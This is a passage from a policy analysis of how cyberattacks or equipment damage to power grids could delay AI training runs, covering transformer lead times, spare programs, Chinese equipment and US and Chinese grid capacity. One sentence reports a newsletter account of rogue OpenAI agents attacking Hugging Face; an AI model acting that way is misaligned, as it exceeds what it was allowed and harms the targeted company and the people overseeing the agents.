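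Van der Merwe therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let unskilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but the risk of retaliation or escalation makes them much less willing to do so outside a war. Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look much easier, and van der Merwe thinks they may be a more useful warning level for AI companies.

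The gap of four orders of magnitude is between the scenario and what attackers have done, which may be less than they were able to do. Sandworm's aims in Kyiv, for instance, went well beyond an hour's blackout. The finding about operational capacity is more informative because it explains why large attacks have been so rare.

### AI hacking in late 2026

AI may be loosening this limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyber operations have seldom had broad, lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer, who once led cyber policy at the Pentagon, expects AI agents to help most with the shortage of experts, which is a large part of what van der Merwe means by limited operational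 capacity.

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that past cyberattacks on grids often had temporary and reversible effects, but argue that AI will make such attacks more like physical weapons. Bahrami works for a company that develops AI for offensive security, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject.

Recent events suggest that AI systems are quickly getting better at hacking. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety describes how rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that some models let attackers do in days or weeks what used to take months or years.

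However, Hugging Face is an internet company, and hacking it is very different from keeping a power grid down. The same newsletter treats a fully autonomous AI attack on critical infrastructure as a future event. Defenders also have the new models. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program that uses AI to find software flaws and send fixes to infrastructure companies. Coe points out that the program's value depends on how fast utilities install the fixes.

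Van der Merwe's finding about what attackers can organize may therefore soon be out of date. But the fear of retaliation, which van der Merwe thinks restrains the strongest states, does not depend on how skilled their hackers are.

### Cutting off a single site

A rival that wanted to delay one training run would need access only to the systems that supply one site, which are far fewer targets than van der Merwe's attackers would have. It would largely avoid the difficulty of coordinating attacks on dozens of utilities. China already has the skilled staff for an operation of this size, and AI would help it less than it would help a weaker attacker.

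*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes two scenarios closer to this scale. The smaller is sabotage of a mid-size American utility with about 500,000 customers. In the larger, an attack cuts power to around 1 million customers and 3 to 5 GW of demand, as much as several of the largest training sites draw together. The attackers in the larger scenario want an option they could use quickly in a crisis without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain. To calculate risk, both scenarios assume an attacker on the level of a leading cyber institution. This suggests that even the smaller attack would be beyond most criminals, though it doesn't prove that only such an institution could succeed.

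Sustaining an outage would be the harder problem. In every case where the outage's length is known, power returned within four days. Suppose a site without backup power lost its supply for six hours, as some Ukrainian customers did in 2015. If it then had to redo an hour of lost work and took four hours to restart, a 100-day training run would finish 11 hours late, a delay of about half a percent. A site with working generators might lose no time.

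The attackers could try to cut the power repeatedly. Short daily outages would slow a training run considerably, and a utility that does not know how hackers got in cannot be sure that they have gone. CERT Polska needed more than three months to trace the attack on the smaller Polish plant. But the first unexplained outage would alert the utility, which could then disconnect the affected systems and operate the equipment by hand. In May 2026, CISA started CI Fortify, a program that helps utilities prepare to isolate vital systems and keep working during an attack (The Washington Times, 2026). Researchers have also begun to study whether attackers could disturb a power system through the AI workloads it serves, as in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026).

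To stop a site for months with a single attack, hackers would probably have to damage equipment. Stuxnet proved that malicious software can wreck industrial machines, and in a 2007 test, engineers at a US government laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by remote command. A capable state may have a similar weapon for grid equipment and be saving it for a war. If it used one against a training site, the delay would depend on how soon the owner could replace the damaged equipment.

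## How long damaged grid equipment takes to replace

A rival that wants to delay a training run gains little by destroying equipment that a utility can replace in two days, but a two-year replacement could leave the site unable to compete, because leading developers release new models every few months. Repair time therefore matters more than how easy the damage was to cause.

Power can also return before operators replace the damaged equipment, as it did at Heathrow, and spares can shorten the repair, as they did in Ukraine. The longest waits occur only when the equipment is beyond repair, operators cannot route power around it, and no suitable spare is available.

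### Why large power transformers are slow to replace

A transformer has two sets of copper windings around a steel core, and the ratio of turns between them sets the ratio of voltages. Lowering 345,000 volts to 34,500, for example, takes ten turns on one side for each turn on the other. Each large unit has to match the voltages, load and physical space of a particular substation, so a spare built for one may be useless at another. The trade fair CWIEME Berlin notes that makers have to test and certify every large unit individually and cannot mass-produce them. *Making the connection*, by the energy research company Wood Mackenzie, links the longest waits, close to three years, to custom design.

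A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes less energy. In the United States, only Cleveland-Cliffs makes it, at plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio, according to *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026). However, factory capacity may limit the supply of large transformers more than steel does. Wood Mackenzie reported that the steel's price had fallen 60 to 70 percent while waits for these transformers remained long.

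Few American factories can build the largest transformers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* counts two that can make the large transformers needed for data centers critical to defense. It gives no source for the count, and the number depends on what size of transformer is considered. Manufacturers are adding capacity, but new plants take years to open. Hitachi Energy announced a large transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and expected to open it in 2028.

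A finished transformer is also hard to move. One weighing hundreds of tons needs a special railcar or a slow trailer with many axles, and the carrier has to check bridges and obtain permits along the route. Crews usually drain the oil and remove some parts before the trip. At the substation they reassemble the transformer, dry its insulation, refill it and test it.

### Lead times, prices and imports

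A lead time is the wait between ordering equipment and receiving it. The most detailed recent figures come from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), the company's own summary, adds a figure for switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that route power and disconnect faults. Its *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* (2026) estimates shortages for 2026.

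| Measure | Figure | How it was gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time, power transformers, mid-2025 | 128 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie survey |
| Lead time, transformers that raise a power plant's voltage, mid-2025 | 144 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie survey |
| Lead time, largest transformers, 2024 | Up to 210 weeks | NERC figure, cited by Derentz and colleagues |
| Lead time, switchgear, mid-2025 | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie survey |
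| Price of power transformers, 2019–2025 | Up 77 percent | Wood Mackenzie market data |
| Shortage of power transformers | 30 percent in 2025, 15 percent in 2026 | Wood Mackenzie estimates of yearly supply and demand |
| Imported share of large transformers | About 80 percent, historically | Cited by Derentz and colleagues without a method |

Wood Mackenzie groups its lead times by type of transformer, not by voltage, so waits for the largest transformers may be longer than its averages. A high-voltage circuit breaker may likewise take much longer than the 44-week average for switchgear.

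NERC put the average transformer lead time in 2024 at roughly 120 weeks. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives the same figure for that year. Both figures may come from the same survey, in which case the second isn't independent evidence for the first.

Price estimates differ more. Derentz and colleagues write that utilities report paying four to six times what transformers cost before 2022, far above Wood Mackenzie's 77 percent increase in the table. Wood Mackenzie's figure is a market average, while the utilities may be describing urgent orders or unusual designs. Either way, price is a minor obstacle for the owner of a gigawatt site, who loses far more money from idle chips than from an expensive transformer.

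The transformer shortage appears to have halved between 2025 and 2026, but not for every buyer. Wood Mackenzie finds it worst among transformers rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 MW) or more. In the Argonne design for a gigawatt of computing, each of the eight large transformers has to carry about 125 MW. A training site of this size therefore needs the transformers that are in shortest supply.

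### Restoring a site with and without a spare

If an attack cuts off all power to a training site during a 100-day run and the site has no other supply, the run is delayed by almost exactly the repair time.

If a compatible spare is nearby, replacement takes only as long as transport and installation. In a 2012 test, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three transformers designed to be light and easy to install from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week. The crews knew the test was coming, and an ordinary spare would take longer, so the table uses six weeks as an illustrative round number.

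| Replacement | Time without power | Run finishes on |
|---|---|---|
| Spare designed for quick transport | 7 days | Day 107 |
| Ordinary compatible spare | 42 days | Day 142 |
| New switchgear, average lead time | 308 days | Day 408 |
| New transformer, average lead time | 896 days | Day 996 |
| New transformer, longest lead time | 1,470 days | Day 1,570 |

A developer in a close race might lose its lead after a six-week delay. If the delay lasted two and a half years, its model would almost certainly be obsolete before it was finished. The length of the delay depends on whether a suitable transformer already exists and the owner can get it.

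The longer delays are unlikely in practice. If a site lost one of its eight large transformers and the other seven had no spare capacity, it would still have seven-eighths of its power. A training run that takes 100 days at full power would then take about 114 days. A company that lost its whole supply would also try to get replacements sooner, such as by taking transformers ordered for its other projects or paying another customer for a place in the queue.

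That queue accounts for much of the lead time. Wood Mackenzie found that transformers took about 50 weeks to arrive in 2021 and 120 in 2024. They are unlikely to have become that much harder to build in three years, so most of the extra 70 weeks probably comes from full order books and scarce parts. A buyer who could skip the queue might therefore still wait about a year, more than three times as long as the training run.

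The US government may be able to move a buyer to the front of the queue. Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, lets the government require companies to fill defense orders before others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* reports that in March 2026 the Trump administration gave the Department of Energy authority to allocate energy contracts under Title I. Harris and Harris thought this sort of special power could shorten the wait for key components. But it does not bind factories in South Korea or Mexico, and most large transformers used in the United States have come from abroad. It also creates no new capacity, so other customers would wait longer.

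### American spares and federal money

American utilities began to pool spare transformers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Edison Electric Institute, an association of utilities, started the Spare Transformer Equipment Program in 2006. Members keep an agreed amount of spare capacity and must sell it to another member if a terrorist attack has disabled that member's substations and the president has declared an emergency. Grid Assurance, a company founded by several utilities, instead stores transformers and other equipment in warehouses for its subscribers.

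These arrangements are better suited to a large attack on the public grid than to a limited attack on a single training site. A president might not declare an emergency over an unexplained fire at one substation, particularly if the neighbors still had power. The program is also for utilities, so an AI company that owns its transformers would need its own spares or a contract with someone who has them. Most owners of gigawatt sites could afford this, since their computing hardware costs tens of billions of dollars.

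In 2015, Congress asked the Department of Energy to plan a national transformer reserve, but in 2017 the department recommended that the country rely on industry programs instead. After a large cloud outage in October 2025, the Foreign Policy Research Institute called again for a strategic reserve of key grid components.

The Trump administration has concentrated on expanding production. On April 20, 2026, the president declared transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, core steel and other grid equipment essential to national defense. *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), published in the Federal Register, calls the country's capacity to produce and install such equipment "dangerously limited." Section 303 allows the Department of Energy to buy equipment, commit to future purchases and help pay for new production. The determination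 waives the section's usual procedural requirements. The Biden administration issued similar determinations in June 2022, including one for transformers, but the shortage continued.

Congress has appropriated $1 billion for energy projects considered critical to national security. The department's announced plans for DPA money include:

- **Coal:** up to $500 million for 13 power plants and new export infrastructure, described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*.
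- **Alaska:** up to $150 million toward a 223-mile transmission line, which would give the state's main grid a second high-voltage route between its southern and interior regions. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) puts the total cost at $418 million.
- **Virginia and West Virginia:** up to $50 million for better wires and monitoring on existing lines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) expects the work to take 48 months and add about 290 MW of transmission capacity.

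None of these three plans would build a transformer factory or buy a stock of spares. The Alaska line would make that grid less dependent on a single route, but no gigawatt training site is known to rely on it. The Virginia project would add less than a third of what one gigawatt site needs.

A separate offer of $237 million addresses the problem more directly. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid* (2026), up to $50 million would go to refurbishing and reusing grid equipment and up to $187 million to American-made materials and parts. The department does not describe this as DPA money. Refurbished transformers could reach a damaged substation sooner than new ones, but the department began inviting applications on October 30, too recently for the program to have affected lead times.

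### What the United States buys from China

American dependence on China is heaviest in batteries. China makes well over 80 percent of the world's supply, according to Derentz and colleagues. China was only the third-largest source of American grid battery imports in the first half of 2026, behind South Korea and Japan, but systems from allied countries often contain Chinese parts. Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at Wood Mackenzie, estimated in Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* that removing every Chinese battery would eliminate 95 percent of American storage systems. Krejsa adds that China also controls most production of power electronics, the components that convert electricity from one form to another.

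The United States historically bought few large transformers from China, and most utilities have avoided Chinese suppliers since President Trump first restricted them in 2020. Data center companies have been less cautious because Chinese manufacturers deliver sooner. Boucher found that American imports of Chinese transformers had quadrupled since 2023, as demand from data centers grew. The imports grew from a low base, and the increase doesn't show China's share of the market. But it does mean that a Chinese transformer is more likely to be at a new training site than in an ordinary utility substation.

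China accounts for over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. An American buyer who orders a transformer from a factory in a third country could therefore still depend on Chinese steel.

### The evidence for hidden access

On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the high-voltage grid. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), gives two reasons: the equipment "might have digital backdoors" that allow remote access, and a trade disruption could cut off the supply.

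The public evidence shows only that grid equipment might contain backdoors. In 2019, federal officials seized a Chinese-built transformer and sent it to a national laboratory to be examined. Derentz and colleagues cite the case as a sign of how seriously successive governments have taken the danger, but no hidden device is publicly known to have been found in the transformer. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Its unnamed sources did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices were found. Such a device could provide secret access, but it could also have been added carelessly for maintenance.

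The risk of remote interference depends on the component. A transformer's windings and core contain no software, although its monitoring and control equipment may. Batteries and inverters need software to work, and their makers often update it remotely. Derentz and colleagues are particularly concerned about the systems that manage large batteries, because someone could manipulate them from a distance. A training site with Chinese batteries could therefore be more exposed than one with a Chinese transformer.

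The question also matters less because Volt Typhoon entered American utilities through their computer networks, and replacing Chinese hardware would leave those routes open.

The 2020 order led to a ban aimed at suppliers associated with China, but the government revoked the ban after a review under President Biden, according to SecurityWeek. The revocation does not prove that the equipment was safe, since a government can drop a ban because it is expensive or badly designed.

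The 2026 order goes further by letting the secretary of energy require owners to disconnect or remove installed equipment. The law firm Reed Smith's analysis, *Executive Order 14420 Restricts Foreign Equipment in the U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), explains that the order bans a transaction only if the secretary judges it both connected to a covered foreign entity and unacceptably risky. Before ordering a removal, the secretary must also consider reliability and whether secure replacements are available. The detailed rules are due in late December 2026.

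Industry groups welcomed the aim but objected that the restrictions are based on geography instead of what the equipment can do (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). It is also unclear how much data center equipment the rules will cover. Boucher initially thought they would apply only up to the substation transformer, but the order's list of equipment includes backup generators and some uninterruptible power supplies.

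### Withholding exports

China could exploit its position by refusing to sell. It has already restricted exports of certain minerals and rare earths. A similar limit on transformers, batteries or core steel would require no hidden access or covert operation and would damage nothing, so it would carry less risk of war than sabotage.

A Chinese ban on transformer exports would work slowly. An installed transformer keeps running when its manufacturer stops exporting, so a training site already in operation would lose no computing time. The ban would affect sites under construction and later repairs. A rival that had damaged a substation could prolong the outage by blocking the sale of replacements, but only if buyers could not find them elsewhere. Blocking sales might also reveal who was behind the damage. In peacetime, an export ban would cost Chinese companies sales and encourage the United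 States and its allies to build their own factories.

American restrictions could have some of the same effect. Wood Mackenzie expects the August order to worsen the transformer shortage and data centers to bear most of the impact. The government may decide that a longer wait is worth the reduced risk of interference. But if the main danger is physical damage, refusing the fastest available replacement would make an attack more effective, at least until other suppliers catch up.

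### China's own factories

China is in a better position to replace its own losses. Its manufacturers supply the domestic grid, including transformers for ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry direct current at 800,000 volts or more and alternating current at 1,000,000 volts or more. They also have enough capacity left to deliver to American data centers faster than other suppliers. China makes most of the world's transformer steel, and two state-owned companies run nearly all of its grid. In an emergency, the Chinese government could order a factory to supply a damaged substation before filling export orders, while the US government would have to negotiate with foreign manufacturers for many of its replacements.

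Chinese equipment can still be slow to replace, because a factory has to design, build and test each large transformer, and the most powerful ones are as difficult to move in China as anywhere else. Faster delivery to American customers is also only indirect evidence of how long a Chinese utility would wait. But American lead times in 2021 suggest that the wait without a queue is about a year. If so, a country that can clear the queue by decree could save well over a year on each large transformer it has to replace.

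## Power for AI in the United States and China

A replacement transformer doesn't help if the grid has no power to send through it. A developer that loses a gigawatt of supply can replace it only if the region has that much to spare and the lines can carry it to the site. China has about three times as much generating capacity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster.

### The two systems in figures

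Most of the American figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002. The net changes for gas, coal and nuclear power come from Electrek (2026), and the wind figure comes from North American Clean Energy.

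The Chinese totals come from China's National Energy Administration, as reported in Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The additions by source are calculated from those totals and their growth rates. The International Energy Agency (IEA) published the data center estimates in April 2025. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and one gigawatt running all year delivers 8.76 TWh.

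| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity, end of 2025 | About 1,250 GW, without batteries | 3,890 GW |
| Solar added in 2025 | 27 GW | About 314 GW |
| Wind added in 2025 | 6 GW | About 120 GW |
| Other power plants, net change in 2025 | Gas up 5.7 GW, coal down 4.4 GW, nuclear up 0.06 GW | Up about 110 GW in total |
| Batteries added in 2025 | 15 GW | About 62 GW |
| Expected additions in 2026 | 86 GW, including 24 GW of batteries | More than 400 GW, mostly wind and solar |
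| Electricity in 2025 | About 4,400 TWh generated | 10,368 TWh consumed |
| Capacity other than wind and solar, above the 2025 peak in demand | Roughly 20 to 25% | About 36% |
| Transmission | 322 miles of lines of 345,000 volts or more finished in 2024 | More than 40 UHV lines in service |
| Data center use, 2024 and forecast for 2030 | 183 TWh, rising to about 420 TWh | About 104 TWh, rising to about 280 TWh |
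| Wait for a large connection | Up to seven years in northern Virginia | No official figure |

The table gives China's electricity consumption rather than generation because the National Bureau of Statistics reports generation only for larger producers, which generated 9,716 TWh in 2025. The consumption figure is from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Consumption rose 5 percent from the year before, or about 490 TWh, which is more than the IEA expects all American data centers to need in 2030.

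Forecasts of data center demand vary widely. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that American AI data centers alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At full power all year, they would use 876 TWh, about twice the IEA's forecast for all American data centers. Data centers do not run at full power constantly, but that explains only part of the difference.

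The row on spare capacity is a rough substitute for a reserve margin, which is the capacity a grid has beyond its expected peak demand, as a share of that peak. In July 2025, demand peaked at about 1,508 GW in China and 759 GW in the mainland United States. China had about 2,050 GW of power plants to meet its peak, not counting wind and solar. A real reserve margin would be lower in both countries because some plants are always broken down or short of fuel or water, though it would also include some credit for wind and solar.

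By this measure, China's lead in spare capacity is much smaller than its lead in total capacity. A national margin also doesn't show regional shortages. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expected supply and demand to balance overall in 2026, with tight supply in some regions in summer, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*.

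### Firm supply from solar and wind

Firm supply is power that a customer can count on at any hour. A gigawatt of solar panels delivers a gigawatt only in strong sunlight and nothing at night, so a country's total capacity overstates its firm supply by more as the share of solar and wind grows.

According to China's own figures, wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 percent of its electricity that year. This works out to an average output of about 16 percent of rated capacity. Output is this low partly because grid operators sometimes cut it when power lines are full or demand is weak. At the same rate, the 430 GW of wind and solar that China added in 2025 would supply about 69 GW on average.

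American wind and solar farms produce more for their size than Chinese ones, typically averaging about a third of rated capacity for wind and a quarter for large solar farms. The 33 GW that American developers added in 2025 should produce around 8.6 GW on average. China added about 13 times as much wind and solar capacity as the United States, but only about eight times as much expected output.

A solar farm's average output overstates how much power it can reliably supply. PJM, the grid operator whose region includes northern Virginia, credits a solar farm with about a tenth of its rated capacity or less when it calculates reserves, because the risk of a shortage is often highest on winter mornings and evenings. To supply a steady gigawatt from solar alone, a developer would need about 4 GW of panels and enough batteries to cover perhaps 16 hours without useful sunlight, with more for cloudy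 weeks. Ostrovsky points out that most grid batteries run down after a few hours.

A training site needs steady power, so China's 110 GW of other new plants is the more relevant figure. Most of that capacity is coal-fired. The United States added almost no net firm capacity in 2025 because coal closures offset most of the growth in gas.

### Waiting for power in the United States

American power plants and large customers have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator or utility adds each project to a computer model of the network, checks which lines and transformers would overload, and works out which upgrades the project needs. If a project withdraws, the results can change for those behind it in the queue, and engineers have to repeat some of the studies.

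*FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026) reports that about 125 GW of proposed generation and storage was waiting in November 2026 to connect to the grid of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs much of the grid between Louisiana and the Canadian border. Much of that capacity will never be built. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 13 percent of the capacity that applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

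The queues of customers are also inflated because developers often submit the same data center to several utilities and build only where they get the best offer. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, notes that federal regulators have warned about this double counting. In Texas, requests had reached 474 GW by August 2026, more than five times the state grid's record demand as of the end of 2025.

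Projects in northern Virginia can still wait up to seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). AI developers can hardly plan that far ahead. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a pace that would increase it about fivefold in two years.

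Gas plants can provide firm power, but large gas turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of them, and by late 2025 buyers were reserving deliveries for the end of the decade. American developers planned to complete only 6.3 GW of gas capacity in 2026, enough for about five of the largest training sites if all of it went to them. Smaller turbines are quicker to get. The company that built the Colossus sites in Tennessee used them to start a 140 MW data center in 122 days.

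The shortage is already visible in PJM's reserves. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. The December 2025 auction, for the year beginning in June 2027, fell about 6.6 GW short of what PJM needed. That left an expected reserve margin of 14.8 percent, below the target of 20 percent. The shortfall leaves less spare capacity during extreme weather or after an attack, though it doesn't make blackouts certain. NERC has also warned of possible shortages in Texas and the Midwest.

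Sofi puts planned data center capacity in PJM's region at 48.5 GW, roughly 30 percent of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. If a training site there lost its power supply, its operator would have to look for a replacement in one of the country's most crowded power markets.

### Local opposition and the question of who pays

Many people who live near data centers now object to the noise, the water use and above all the possible effect on electricity bills. In mid-2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers, which she said would protect residents from paying for transmission lines built for customers who might never arrive. In September, the board of Loudoun County, at the center of Virginia's data center industry, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data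 center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

The evidence on how data centers affect electricity bills is mixed. Sofi cites PJM's independent market monitor, which calculated that the auction for 2027–28 would have cost about $9.9 billion without data centers, instead of $16.4 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from data centers that did not exist yet, so households could pay for demand that never appears. But the calculation holds the supply of power plants largely fixed, and an agreed price ceiling and floor affected both totals. Ostrovsky finds that, over a longer period, states with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average.

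In March 2026, large technology companies signed a White House pledge to provide or buy the power they need and to pay for the infrastructure that serves them. Enforcing the pledge is complicated because federal regulators oversee wholesale markets, while states set most retail prices. Sofi argues that no institution has authority over both.

### Federal and state rules for large customers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and six regional grid operators, including PJM. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. They had to address five subjects:

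- faster studies of requests for transmission service
- who pays for new transmission
- data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for customers who can reduce their demand
- studies of power plants built to serve large customers nearby

*FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, stresses that the orders did not themselves change any rule. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

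PJM had proposed connecting some data centers before there was enough generation for them, provided it could curtail them (order them to cut their demand) when power ran short. Customers who brought their own new generation would have avoided curtailment. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

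On November 16, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single year-long review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators proposed rules on flexible demand, new generation and the disclosure of costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the five sets of proposals as sweeping. The proposals need FERC's approval, so a developer planning a site in late 2026 cannot yet be sure which rules will apply.

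Texas mostly makes its own rules because its main grid has few links to the rest of the country and lies largely outside FERC's authority. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, covers customers with demand of at least 75 MW. Those that connect after 2025 must let the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), cut their power in an emergency before or alongside other customers. Developers must also disclose whether they have requested power for the same project elsewhere in the state.

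On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for data centers to connect to the grid until regulators had audited every one that wanted to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT postponed its first joint review of large projects (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). It expected to finish the audit by December, after collecting information from more than 400 large and medium-sized users (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). BloombergNEF, an energy research company, estimated that the pause put 20 percent of planned American data center capacity at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

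Texas regulators nevertheless adopted new connection standards on September 18. They dropped a nonrefundable fee from their March draft and gave developers longer to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). By November 18, the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Those permits are separate from approval to connect to the grid.

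Curtailment rules affect a data center's exposure to attacks on the grid as well as its construction schedule. A developer that accepts interruptible service may connect years earlier, and training can tolerate short interruptions. But if an attack leaves the region short of power, the grid operator can cut that site off first, even if nothing near it is damaged.

### Central planning and long lines in China

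China's government decides how much new power the country will need and directs state-owned companies to build it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, and the National Energy Administration set targets in five-year plans. State-owned companies generate much of the electricity, and state banks lend at low interest rates to them and to the two state-owned grid companies. State Grid, the larger of the two, plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan (more than $550 billion) between 2026 and 2030.

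This system lets China build power plants and lines before customers need them. An American utility usually has to persuade a state regulator that customers need a new line and should pay for it, while a Chinese grid company can build one because the plan requires it. Chinese local governments also have less need to win the support of people living nearby. The drawback is that some plants and lines are underused for years.

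Planning has not prevented power shortages in China. In September 2021, many provinces rationed electricity after coal prices rose and power companies, which could not charge customers more, ran short of fuel. The country had enough power plants but not enough affordable coal to run them. In August 2022, a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan so sharply that the province shut factories, although it continued to send some power to the east under existing agreements.

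Much of China's best wind, sun and coal is in the north and west, while most of its people and industry are in the east. Ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines connect the two regions. A typical direct-current UHV line runs at 800,000 volts and can carry about 8 GW. The most powerful one runs at 1,100,000 volts, has a design capacity of 12 GW, and stretches about 3,300 kilometers from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east. Engineers use direct current for the longest routes because it loses less energy over those distances, but it requires a converter station at each end to convert the power from alternating current and back.

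The United States has no lines at these voltages, and its highest-voltage lines carry alternating current at 765,000 volts. It also builds long lines slowly because they cross several states, each with its own regulators and landowners.

UHV lines let an eastern province draw on power plants it could not otherwise reach, which helps if local plants fail. But if an 8 GW line fails at full load, the province immediately loses as much power as six of the largest training sites would use. Planners hold reserves to cover the loss of one line, but losing several together could exceed those reserves. The lines cross thousands of kilometers of open country, and the converter stations contain custom equipment that can be slow to replace.

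An accident in Brazil shows how a failure on such a line can spread. In March 2018, an equipment fault cut off a new 800,000-volt line that was carrying about 4 GW from the Belo Monte dam in the Amazon. The disturbance blacked out much of northern and northeastern Brazil and disconnected about 18 GW of demand in total. Operators restored most of the power within hours. The same fault might have done less harm in China, because Brazil's northern grid was much smaller than an eastern Chinese one and the operators had not set its protection correctly for this kind of failure.

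### Computing in the west

A training site near power plants can avoid the long transmission lines. In February 2022, China launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program to move data centers toward cheap energy. It designated eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou in the north and west. Services that need a fast response stay near the eastern cities, while storage, large batch jobs and model training can move west because a delay of a few hundredths of a second does not affect them much. The government also told new data centers in the hubs to get at least 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. Huawei's site at Horinger is in the Inner Mongolian hub.

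A data center in Inner Mongolia is closer to large coal, wind and solar plants than one in Shanghai and depends less on power imported from other provinces. It still needs local lines, substations and transformers. It also still depends on the grid under the renewable target, because data centers can meet such targets partly by buying certificates while coal plants supply their power at night.

The amount of spare supply at each hub is not public. The western provinces export large amounts of electricity and could in principle keep some of it for a data center in an emergency. But grid companies may already have promised that power to eastern customers, and cutting exports would move the shortage to another province. Eastern hubs have less spare power to draw on in a hot summer, when air conditioning raises demand across the region at once.

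Some of the data center capacity in western China is also idle for reasons unrelated to power. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many new Chinese data centers had few customers, and cited Chinese press estimates that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had built quickly, often with chips or in locations that AI companies did not want. An empty hall with a power connection might help a damaged site recover, but only if the hall's owner could fill it with suitable chips.

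### Whether power or chips will decide the race

Many analysts regard electricity as America's main disadvantage in AI. CSIS calls it "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, and Krejsa thinks China has already secured an advantage in deploying power quickly and cheaply. The technology analyst Rui Ma reports that OpenAI urged the White House in 2025 to aim for 100 GW of new capacity a year. Ma compares the 51 GW that the United States added in 2024 with China's 429 GW.

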